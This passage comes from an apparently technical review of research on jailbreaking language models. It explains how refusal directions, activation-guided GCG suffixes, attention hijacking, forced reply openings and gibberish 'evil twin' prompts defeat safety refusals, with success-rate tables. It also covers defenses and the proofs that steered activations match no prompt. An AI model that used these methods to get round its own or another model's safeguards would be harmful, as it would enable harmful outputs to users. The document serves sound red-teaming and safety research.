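They proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They trained directions with a penalty for violating this and found several that controlled refusal while barely affecting one another. Each was weaker than the last, but removing four of them together from Gemma 2 2B worked better than removing the difference in means. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism,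 though it would be stronger if they hadn't trained all the directions on the same target replies.

Studies from 2026 suggest that the answer depends on the kind of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusing to help with crimes, saying that a question lacks information and wrongly refusing harmless requests. Most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction instead changed the style of the refusal, such as a moral objection or a reminder that the model isn't human. In their main results, Joad and colleagues added the directions so strongly that the models refused almost everything, which would hide differences,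 but they found a similar pattern at weaker strengths.

Removal gave less uniform results. The table shows the share of refusals that turned into compliance:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best direction from one kind of refusal | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| One direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

These results partly support the original claim, because the mixture gives only one direction. A direction estimated from a narrow set of requests can miss much of what the different refusals share. When Joad and colleagues broke the directions down into smaller features, they found a core set that recurred across the 11 kinds of refusal and many features specific to particular styles or subjects.

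*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examines how many directions an intervention needs. For refusals that come from safety training, one was enough in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and adding more helped little. Several different directions worked about equally well. An explicit instruction to refuse harmful requests didn't protect these models, unlike Llama 2's system prompt.

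When the model was instructed to refuse every request, even five directions did not reliably control refusal. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues took the safety directions from activations at the end of the prompt, but the general ones from the end of complete replies. Removing the safety directions also had little effect on the instructed refusals, which suggests that the model produces them in another way.

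Other results depend on the task too. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that activations vary along more dimensions when models wrongly refuse harmless requests than when they refuse harmful ones. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, removed several dimensions at once from Qwen models and got better results than with other methods. But *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) points out that even when refusal has many dimensions, an attacker may not have to remove them all. Removing each extra direction also takes away some of the model's capacity.

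The clearest exception is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing a direction computed at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent compliance. Removing a direction averaged over the model's reasoning stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

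*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tried the reverse on small Qwen models, testing whether adding a refusal direction would restore refusal under an attack that writes the start of the model's reply. Adding the direction did not restore refusal at any strength tested. The refusal signal was still detectable in the activations, but a classifier that used all the dimensions detected it better than any single direction did. In SmolLM2 1.7B, one direction was essentially enough to detect it.

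In the chat models of 2023 and 2024, one well-chosen direction is usually enough to control safety refusals, although others also work. GPT-OSS-20B suggests that one direction may not be enough in newer reasoning models.

### Searching for text that suppresses the direction

A user who can only send text can't edit activations, but might find text that has the same effect. Cakar and colleagues, whose Soft-GCG attack appeared earlier, tested this with a second method, Activation-Guided GCG. It keeps GCG's search over token swaps but replaces the token-forcing loss with

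L = average of (*r̂* · *h*)²

over a chosen set of layers and positions. The loss is zero when the activations have no component along the refusal direction, and it requires no target reply.

Cakar and colleagues used the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found for Llama 2 7B, at layer 14 and the last position in the prompt. They optimised suffixes for five versions of the objective and tested them on new harmful requests. The table compares these suffixes with GCG and with removing the direction from the activations.

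| Method | Where it acts | Success by phrase matching | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | Opening of the reply | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Single | Layer 14, last position | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Negative | Same place, with the component pushed below zero | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| Layer | Layer 14, all positions | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| Token | All layers, last position | 76% | 0% | 0% |
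| All | All layers, all positions | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Direct removal | Activations edited | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The broadest objective scored 91% on phrase matching, close to the 98% for direct removal, but only 1% on the HarmBench classifier, where direct removal scored 62%. The suffix removed stock refusal phrases but almost never produced a harmful answer.

The 62% for direct removal shows that Llama 2 could write such answers, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the failure. There are several other likely reasons:

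- Removal changes only one component of each activation. A suffix changes the others too, and may damage the model's representation of the request.
- Attention only looks backwards, so a suffix can't affect the activations at the request's own tokens, which come before it. Removal acts there too, and continues while the model writes its reply.
- The loss gives no credit for answering. GCG's target at least restates the request, while Activation-Guided GCG would accept a suffix that changed the subject.

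The search was also weak, since ordinary GCG did far worse here than it had against this model in 2023. Cakar and colleagues ran both searches for only 200 steps, so a longer search might find text that has a stronger effect.

Other searches have had more success. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* optimised a separate suffix for each of 22 harmful requests, to move the activations towards a target state. On Gemma 2 2B, the suffixes succeeded on 90.9% of requests as judged by phrase matching and 27.3% as judged by HarmBench, compared with 36.4% and 13.6% for GCG. On Qwen3 1.7B, GCG did better on both measures, with 100% and 50.0% against 90.9% and 40.9%. The HarmBench gaps amount to only three requests on Gemma and two on Qwen, so they don't show that either loss is better.

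Wollschläger and colleagues added a term to GCG's token-forcing loss to suppress one of their independent refusal directions. The resulting suffixes greatly reduced that direction's presence in the activations and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction directly. This shows that prompts can suppress at least some refusal directions and elicit harmful answers, so the direction isn't merely a product of editing activations.

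Because the broadest objective succeeded, Cakar and colleagues conclude that refusal is distributed across the network. *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, an earlier workshop abstract of the same work, reported that suppressing the refusal direction at a single layer and position worked better than suppressing it everywhere, and concluded instead that refusal is "causally localized".

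The results in the later version support neither conclusion. All beats Single by 91% to 84% under phrase matching, but Single leads by 4% to 1% under HarmBench. Broadening the objective doesn't consistently help either. Extending it to every position or to every layer did worse than targeting the single site, and extending it to both did better only under phrase matching.

The experiment compares how well five losses guide a search. Cakar and colleagues acknowledge that a broader loss may simply provide a more informative gradient. Two of the losses, Token and All, apply the layer-14 direction at every layer, although other layers may represent refusal along different directions. To find out where refusal depends on this direction, researchers would have to remove it from one layer or position at a time and measure how often the model still refuses.

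## What an optimised suffix does inside the model

A suffix that looks like noise can still have a precise effect, because its effect depends on how its tokens change the activations at later positions. The tokens change these activations through attention, the only part of a language model that moves information between positions. Researchers can therefore trace the effect by blocking attention between chosen parts of the text and checking whether the attack still works.

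In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied suffixes found with GCG. They collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for a single harmful request, and combined them with 741 requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. A trained classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of at least 0.65 as a success. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

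### The last tokens before the reply

A suffix sits between the request and the few formatting tokens just before the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked one attention connection at a time, in every layer. Nearly every attack failed when the formatting tokens couldn't attend to the suffix, but few failed when the opening words of the reply couldn't attend to it.

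They then tried the reverse on 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one attack had failed and the other had succeeded. The researchers ran the failed prompt and replaced the attention outputs at its formatting tokens with those from the successful one. Most of the failed attacks now worked, although the prompt's text had not changed. Also replacing the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply raised the success rate slightly further. Most of the suffix's effect therefore passes through a few token positions before the model starts its reply.

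These positions also hold unusually clear information about harm. *Any-Depth Alignment*, a 2025 paper on stopping harmful replies already under way, reinserted the formatting tokens partway through the reply and found that their activations separated harmful from harmless text much better than those at the reply's last token. This may be why a suffix that changes these few activations can have such a large effect.

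### How much the suffix contributes

Because attention adds up contributions from different positions, Ben-Tov and colleagues can define a dominance score, the share of the output that comes from the suffix:

D = (*a*_suffix · *a*) / (*a* · *a*)

Here *a* is a layer's attention output at the last formatting token, and *a*_suffix is the part that comes from the suffix. If *a* is (3, 4) and the suffix contributes (3, 3), the suffix's score is (9 + 12)/25 = 0.84. The remaining text contributes (0, 1) and scores 0.16. The parts' scores always add up to 1.

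Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with other text placed after the same 30 harmful requests, including random words, trivia, formatting instructions and hand-written commands to comply. The GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as any of these, averaged over the upper half of the layers. The request's contribution shrank. In one example, it began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15. The researchers call this effect "hijacking".

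Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance scores. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 at layer 20, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the highest correlation was 0.62. The relationship held even among prompts that the model refused, so a high score isn't just a by-product of a successful attack. However, many of the suffixes were intermediate steps from the same searches. Dominance rises as a search proceeds, and the number of requests a suffix works on probably does too, so part of the correlation may reflect how far each search had got.

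The interventions are better evidence. When Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG's loss to reward attention from the formatting tokens to the suffix, suffixes optimised for one request worked on more of the other requests. The average share of other requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

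They also tried damping the effect as a defence. They took the strongest 1% of the attention links from the formatting tokens to the user's text and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. This doesn't require knowing which part of the text is a suffix, so a developer could apply it to every prompt. The last two columns give accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Model | Attack success | With damping | MMLU | With damping |
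|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

With damping, attack success fell by more than half on every model. The starting rates are all 60% because the researchers chose prompts of which 60% had already worked. Those prompts also came from searches against the undamped models. An attacker who knew about the damping could optimise against it and might find suffixes that work in some other way.

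Attacks that put the optimised tokens before the request suggest that an attack can succeed even when the model attends more to the request than to those tokens. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found that such prefixes succeeded on 60% of requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 45% for suffixes, and on 35% of requests to Llama 2 7B, compared with 40%. In successful prefix attacks, most layers still gave more attention to the request than to the prefix. This result measures raw attention from the opening of the reply, so it isn't directly comparable with dominance scores. Unlike a suffix, a prefix can change the activations at the request's own tokens, so the model can attend to the request and still get altered information from it.

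### What happens to the refusal signal

Dominance measures only how much a suffix contributes. To study what one adversarial suffix contributes, Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations stayed close to the refusal direction with random suffixes, but with the adversarial suffix they resembled the activations for harmless requests.

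Attention in each layer is split among several parallel units called heads. Arditi and colleagues picked the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction and found that these normally attend to the request. When the adversarial suffix was added, their attention shifted to the suffix and their contribution to refusal fell sharply. This agrees with the hijacking account, though it comes from a single suffix on one small model.

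*Representation Engineering* (2023) found that adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two results are compatible if the model still represents the request as harmful along a separate direction while the signal that normally leads to a refusal is weak.

Transfer experiments by Ball and colleagues also linked a suffix's success to how far it pushed activations away from refusal. Suffixes worked on more requests if they shifted activations at right angles to the refusal direction as well, so they probably do more than weaken the refusal signal.

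*From Stories to Features* (2026) uses vectors that stand for named concepts to measure which concepts a GCG suffix affects most at the last token before the reply. Across models, the activations moved towards concepts such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure". In Qwen3 8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling a request written in cipher, which makes sense given that the suffix looks like gibberish. However, the names are only labels for the vectors, and these measurements don't establish that the shifts cause compliance.

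### Why the opening of a reply matters

A change at a few positions can have such a large effect only if the model does not reassess the request throughout its reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the time mostly did not. The paper measured how much a safety-trained model and its base model differed in predicting each token of harmful answers. In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, a pattern the paper calls shallow safety alignment.

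The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If these are 0.001 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.0009. That looks safe, but an attacker who can get the first token written will get the rest with probability 0.9. Ordinary safety training can end up lowering only the first probability because its examples rarely show a reply that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal.

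Qi and colleagues tested how much the opening of a reply matters by writing it themselves. The base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. In the safety-trained version, starting the reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised the rate from zero to 42.1%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the model's predictions most at the start of the reply. Six updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

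They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on a mix of ordinary conversations and 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and switches to a refusal after up to 100 tokens.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer written in | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens written in | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, same benchmark | 36.5% | 18.4% |
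| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The extra training only slightly reduced the model's win rate against a reference model on a test of general helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Shallow alignment depends on how developers train a model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method whose effect extends much further into the reply. Averaged over three models, it suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe replies 2.7 times as strongly as a standard form of preference training did. Models trained with it were also more robust when researchers wrote the opening of a harmful answer into the reply.

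### More than an agreeable opening

GCG's loss rewards only the opening of a reply, but the suffix also affects what follows. The opening and shallow alignment together explain only part of the attack's success. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the agreeable opening into the reply themselves, GCG suffixes still led to more harmful answers than a row of exclamation marks did. With that opening in place, blocking the formatting tokens' attention to the suffix made more than 60% of the successful attacks fail for most suffixes.

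Results from the model that Qi and colleagues trained further also suggest that an optimised suffix does more than produce an agreeable opening. Starting the model's response with up to 40 tokens of a harmful answer worked at most 4.5% of the time, but GCG worked on 18.4% of the same requests. If the suffix only produced an agreeable opening, it should have worked about as rarely as supplying the opening directly.

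A likely reason is that weakening the refusal signal is an effective way to make an agreeable opening probable, and the weaker signal also affects the rest of the reply. The search would find suffixes that do this even though its loss measures only the opening.

### Nonsense prompts without a jailbreak

Optimised gibberish can do much more than defeat refusals. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable prompts that make a model behave as it does for an ordinary prompt. They sample replies *d*₁ to *d*_*n* to the ordinary prompt *p**, then use GCG to find a prompt *p* that makes those replies about as likely. The search minimises

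(1/*n*) Σ_*i* [log P(*d*_*i* | *p**) − log P(*d*_*i* | *p*)]

With enough samples, this average approaches zero only if the two prompts give the same distribution of replies. Many of the resulting "evil twins" also worked on models other than the one used to find them.

GCG can also find gibberish prompts that make a chat model output a chosen sentence word for word, as Cherepanova and Zou (2024) showed in *Talking Nonsense*. On Llama 2 7B, it succeeded for 55% of toxic sentences, 40% of sentences from Wikipedia and 20% of sentences from corporate emails. Safety training evidently gave little protection, perhaps because the prompts contained no recognisable request to refuse. These rates don't isolate the effect of toxicity, because some collections were also more predictable to the model than others, and predictable text was easier to produce.

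These prompts were fragile. After the removal of a single token, fewer than 20% of them still worked.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) looked at what such prompts contain. They made evil twins for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and for a small model they trained on children's stories with whole words as tokens, so that every token would be readable. For the two models whose training data they could check, the optimised prompts used rarer tokens than the natural prompts. They suggest that models learn rare tokens less thoroughly, which may make those tokens stand out during the search.

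They also removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. One token, often the final punctuation mark, usually mattered far more than the others. In one twin for the story model, removing the final full stop changed the behaviour score by 16.2, while removing the next most influential token changed it by 2.8. Natural prompts showed the same pattern. The original sentence behind that twin also depended mainly on its full stop, whose removal changed the score by 14.8.

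Some of the other tokens also affect the output. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec et al., 2024) studied 208 optimised prompts for the base model Pythia 6.9B. Nearly three quarters could lose at least one of their ten tokens without changing the continuation. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers that many unrelated tokens could replace, while others worked as keywords. In one otherwise unreadable prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed a continuation about the largest city in Arizona into one about the largest city in Canada.

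Models can get a lot of meaning from optimised text that looks like gibberish. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used a gradient-guided search to turn short passages about invented subjects into gibberish, then asked models ordinary questions about them. Five models not used in the search averaged 80% accuracy on the gibberish, 98% on the original passages, and 54% on the original words in shuffled order with some extra symbols. Surviving keywords therefore account for much of the accuracy, but the search adds information that the shuffled text lacks.

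### Is there a separate pathway for gibberish?

Models respond reliably to text unlike anything in their training data, so they might process it differently from ordinary text. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) proposed that models had accidentally developed "a distinct pathway" for it. They compared hand-written prompts with prompts from AutoPrompt, the forerunner of GCG, on factual questions. In the larger of two models, accuracy was 46.1% with the optimised prompts and 28.8% with the hand-written ones.

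The two kinds of prompt also activated largely different units. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds. Units typical of hand-written prompts responded mostly to ordinary words, while many of those typical of optimised prompts responded to code or symbols. A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds using the activations from any layer. However, both models were small by current standards, and the overlap between different kinds tended to be higher in the larger one.

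Melamed and colleagues found a similar separation in their 2025 study. They trained classifiers on a small number of entries in the last token's activation, and these distinguished optimised prompts from natural ones with high accuracy, even though both kinds of prompt produced similar outputs. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions they read from each layer were similar for both kinds of prompt in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged again in the last few.

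But a classifier can detect a difference that has nothing to do with how the model produces its answer. Suppose one entry in the activation is about 8 for natural prompts and about 2 for optimised ones. A classifier can use that entry to separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly, even if later layers use it in the same way for both.

Melamed and colleagues tested whether optimised prompts depend on features of their own. They set to zero the entries in the model's internal representations that best separated optimised from natural prompts, then counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. This changed the predictions more than removing random entries did. In most layers of every model, the effect was about the same for both kinds of prompt. If the entries belonged to a pathway for gibberish, removing them should have affected optimised prompts much more.

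This is good evidence against the simplest version of the separate-pathway claim, in which the features that identify gibberish also process it. A subtler version could still be true, because a pathway might depend on combinations of many entries, none of which differs much on average. Some models also showed larger effects in their first and last layers.

Rakotonirina and colleagues, including all three researchers who first proposed the separate pathway, also found evidence of shared processing. When they applied their tests to ordinary English prompts, they could remove an average of 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation. The last token again mattered most, and shuffling the tokens damaged natural and optimised prompts about equally. They concluded that optimised prompts work through general properties of how language models process text.

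The differences in activations may still be useful to a defender, who can detect an optimised prompt without knowing how it works. Melamed and colleagues suggest running a classifier on an intermediate layer to flag suspicious prompts before the model replies. They trained theirs on twins of ordinary prompts, so its accuracy on jailbreaks could differ. An attacker with the model's weights and a copy of the classifier could also add the classifier's output to the loss and search for a prompt that gets past both.

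## Which internal states a prompt can reach

For a given model and layer, each prompt produces one activation at its last position, which defines a map from prompts to activations. The map is injective if no two prompts produce the same activation, and surjective if every activation comes from some prompt. Steering sets activations directly, and a user could produce the same activations by typing only if some prompt maps to them.

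Prompts can reach almost none of the points in a model's activation space. A toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a maximum prompt length of three accepts 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 prompts, so prompts can reach at most 14 points in its activation space. (An activation at an earlier position is the last activation of a shorter prompt, so this count covers every position.) Real models accept far more prompts, but still a finite number, while a space of real-valued vectors has infinitely many points. It is harder to show that no prompt reaches the particular states produced by steering. The proof builds on an earlier result about injectivity.

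### Why different prompts give different activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost never end in the same internal state. If a developer draws the starting weights at random and trains for any finite number of gradient steps, then with probability one, all prompts that fit in the context window have different activations at the last position. This holds even though some parts of a language model discard information. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales a vector and gives the same output for many inputs.

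The proof treats the model as a function of its weights θ instead of its input. For two prompts *s* and *s*′ with last activations *r*, let

*h*(θ) = ‖*r*(*s*; θ) − *r*(*s*′; θ)‖²

*h* is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. A language model is built from sums, products, exponentials and similar operations, so *h* is analytic, meaning that a Taylor series describes it near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. For example, (θ₁ − θ₂)² is zero only on the line θ₁ = θ₂, which has no area, so a point chosen at random in the plane misses it with probability 1.

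Nikolaou and colleagues rule out "zero everywhere" by finding one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the last tokens differ, they switch off all the layers and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ only earlier, they set one attention head to copy the first differing token to the end. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so all the collision sets together still have no volume. Gradient descent could change this only by mapping a set of weights that has volume to one that has none, and they prove that it doesn't.

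The guarantee that different prompts produce different internal states can fail if someone edits the model by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to each layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but excludes weight or gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are common in practice.

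Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. In each of several models, they compared the last activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. They then took the ten prompts whose activations were closest together and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again they found no collisions.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, which complicates this result. Rounding the weights to 4 bits produced no collisions in Nikolaou and colleagues' tests. Von Strauss rounded the activations and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Some collisions must exist even at 16 bits. An activation of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more prompts of 4,380 tokens than that, so some of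 them must share a last activation. This counting argument doesn't provide a way to find such a pair, and tests on a few billion pairs would almost certainly miss them.

### Recovering a prompt from its activations

If no two prompts produce the same activations, then the activations identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt from the activations at every position in one layer. The activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the algorithm can recover the tokens from left to right.

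If the vocabulary is *a*, *b* and *c*, and the hidden prompt is *ab*, SIPIT first runs the model on each of the three tokens and compares the results with the first recorded activation. Only *a* matches. It then runs the model on *aa*, *ab* and *ac*, compares the results with the second activation, and finds that *b* comes next. Recovering a 20-token prompt this way from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 640,000 trials, instead of a search through every possible prompt.

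SIPIT uses the gradient to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking 28 seconds each on average. Trying tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds. The relaxation method PEZ took even longer and recovered nothing. SIPIT also tolerates noise, as long as the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. It needs the activations at every position. In theory, the activations at the last position should be enough, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

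Researchers studying steering can use SIPIT to test whether any prompt can produce a given series of activations. It either returns the prompt that produces them or reaches a position where no token fits.

### The proof that steered states match no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, adapted the injectivity proof by steering one of the two prompts. They consider steering that adds the same vector *v* at every position, and define

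*g*(θ) = ‖*r*(*s*′; θ) − (*r̃*(*s*; θ) + *v*)‖²

Here *s* is the steered prompt, *s*′ is any candidate match for it, and *r̃* is the activation just before the model adds *v* at that position, with earlier positions already steered. If *g* is zero, *s*′ reproduces the steered state.

The proof is short when *v* is random. The reachable states are isolated points, and a random shift from one will almost surely miss all the others. Formally, *g* is analytic in both the weights and *v*. When *v* is zero, *g* reduces to the function *h* from the injectivity proof, and *h* isn't zero everywhere.

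Real steering vectors, such as a difference in means, are computed from the model's own activations and can produce an activation that exactly matches a prompt's. For example, if the vector is the activation of one harmful prompt minus that of one harmless prompt, subtracting it from the harmful prompt's activation gives exactly the harmless prompt's activation.

Averaging over more prompts breaks the match. Suppose two harmful prompts have activations (4, 3) and (6, 1), and two harmless ones have (1, −1) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 0), which differ by (3, 2). Subtracting this difference from the harmful activations gives (1, 1) and (3, −1), neither of which matches a harmless activation. Mishra and colleagues therefore require at least two prompts in each set. The vector is still an analytic function of the weights, so they again need only one setting of the weights where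 the match fails. They construct one for each way the two prompts can differ.

The proof also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. The paper says that all practical data meets these conditions, but prompts to chat models usually break the second one because they start and end with the same formatting tokens. The proof probably doesn't need this condition. In the case that depends on the last token, a match would require every prompt in one set to end with one token and every prompt in the other set to end with a different one. When both sets end with the same token, its contribution cancels in the subtraction.

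An adversary could instead choose *v* to force a match at one position, but Mishra and colleagues prove that the match then almost surely fails at the next. For example, if the gap between the steered prompt and the candidate is (2, 1) at one position and would be (1, 3) at the next, adding (2, 1) at both closes the first gap but leaves (−1, 2) at the second. The proof assumes that the adversary adds the same vector at every position. An adversary who can write a different vector at each position could copy in the activations of any prompt, so the proof doesn't cover every way of editing activations.

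### Tests on three small models

Mishra and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Gemma 3 1B with two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusal and one that gave the model an "evil" persona. They used ten prompts for each.

SIPIT recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every prompt. When the researchers made it continue with the nearest token at each position, it usually returned the original prompt, sometimes with small errors, even under strong steering. The models behaved as if they had not been steered when given these reconstructed prompts.

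The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, and SIPIT tried the whole vocabulary there without finding a match, so no prompt of any length can match the steered states position by position from the start. The result also goes beyond the theorem, because no token came close to matching. But a prompt could still place other text before the request, and SIPIT can't search for that.

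Mishra and colleagues tested this possibility by putting between 1 and 64 examples before the request, each showing a harmful request and a steered model's answer to it. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing, but its activations on the request and reply were further from the steered activations than they had been with no examples. The distance also rose slightly on the other models. They conclude that the examples and the steering break refusal by different mechanisms.

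Total distance is a crude measure of whether the examples weaken the same signal as steering, because sixty-four examples change a great deal besides refusal. Suppose the first coordinate represents refusal, the normal state is (5, 0) and the steered state is (0, 0). If the examples move the model to (1, 6), the refusal component falls from 5 to 1, but the distance from the steered state rises from 5 to 6.1. Measuring the component along the refusal direction would have been more informative.

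The researchers counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, so some successes weren't harmful answers. With 64 examples, for instance, Llama answered a request for a hacking program with a plan for a social media programme promoting secure networks.

Other searches also failed to find a match. Llama 3.2 1B could copy out a steered reply when told to, but its activations while copying differed from those under steering. Optimising up to 15 free vectors in front of the request didn't reproduce the steered replies either. This is weak evidence, since Schwinn and colleagues used free vectors to get harmful replies from much more resistant models. The search may have been too weak, or requiring one particular reply may have been too strict.

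### An exact match is more than an attacker needs

The theorem would also hold for a change far too small to matter. Adding a random vector of length 0.000000001 to an activation almost surely gives a state that no prompt produces, but the model will behave as before. Because the proof for random vectors doesn't depend on their size, it doesn't show whether steering moves a model far from every state a prompt can produce or only slightly away from one.

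Even ordinary prompts fail this standard when compared with each other. Adding a space to the end of a question usually doesn't change the answer, but it does change the activations. It also changes the model's output probabilities, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which sketches an extension of the injectivity proof to them.

The same problem arises when an attacker removes the refusal direction instead of adding a fixed vector. A natural activation would almost never have a component of exactly zero along that direction, but a prompt that reduced it to 0.001 would presumably work just as well. Wollschläger and colleagues' suffixes suppressed one refusal direction enough to succeed about as often as removing it did.

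Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close a prompt can come to a steered state to future work. Their theorem also doesn't cover rounding, but they got similar results when they repeated their tests on a version of Llama 3.2 1B with 4-bit numbers. The counting argument about collisions applies here too. With limited precision, a steered activation at a single position could in principle exactly match a natural one. A match over a whole sequence is much less likely, because each extra position adds up to 65,536 bits to match but only about 15 bits of freedom in the prompt.

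Other work suggests that standard steering, which adds the same vector at every token, is an especially poor imitation of prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how much an instruction changes the activations at each token of a reply, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. They trained a steering method that sets its strength for each token from the activation there. It imitated prompting better and outperformed the existing steering methods they tested. Some of the distance between steered and prompted states may therefore come from applying the same vector at every token and have little to do with the behaviour the vector causes.

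*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) examines the reverse problem of when steering can reproduce the effect of a prompt. A token influences later positions through its key, which determines how much attention it gets, and its value, the information it contributes. Changing the activation of an existing token changes both. Under certain conditions, one such change can give the existing token the combined effect of itself and an added prompt token, so that an attention head gives exactly the same output as if the prompt token were there. For other states of the position reading this information, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from the states where the match is exact. Matching is generally harder with more tokens. The proof covers a single layer with the surrounding activations held fixed, and Zhu and Zhu don't claim that the whole model would behave identically.

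They also found that steering only the last token of the prompt often kept much of the effect of steering every token, across four models and five tasks. If this holds for refusal, a prompt would have to imitate the steered state at only one position, and SIPIT's failure at the start of the prompt would matter little.

### Steering against a one-word attack

Mishra and colleagues conclude from their theorem that success at steering a model isn't evidence that users can break it with prompts. To support this, they compared steering on seven models with a very simple attack, which forces the reply to begin with one ordinary word that often opens a helpful answer. They call it a black-box attack, although it requires a service that lets the user write the start of the reply. The table gives success rates on 572 harmful requests, where a reply counts as a success if it contains no refusal phrases.

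| Model | No attack | Forced first word | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

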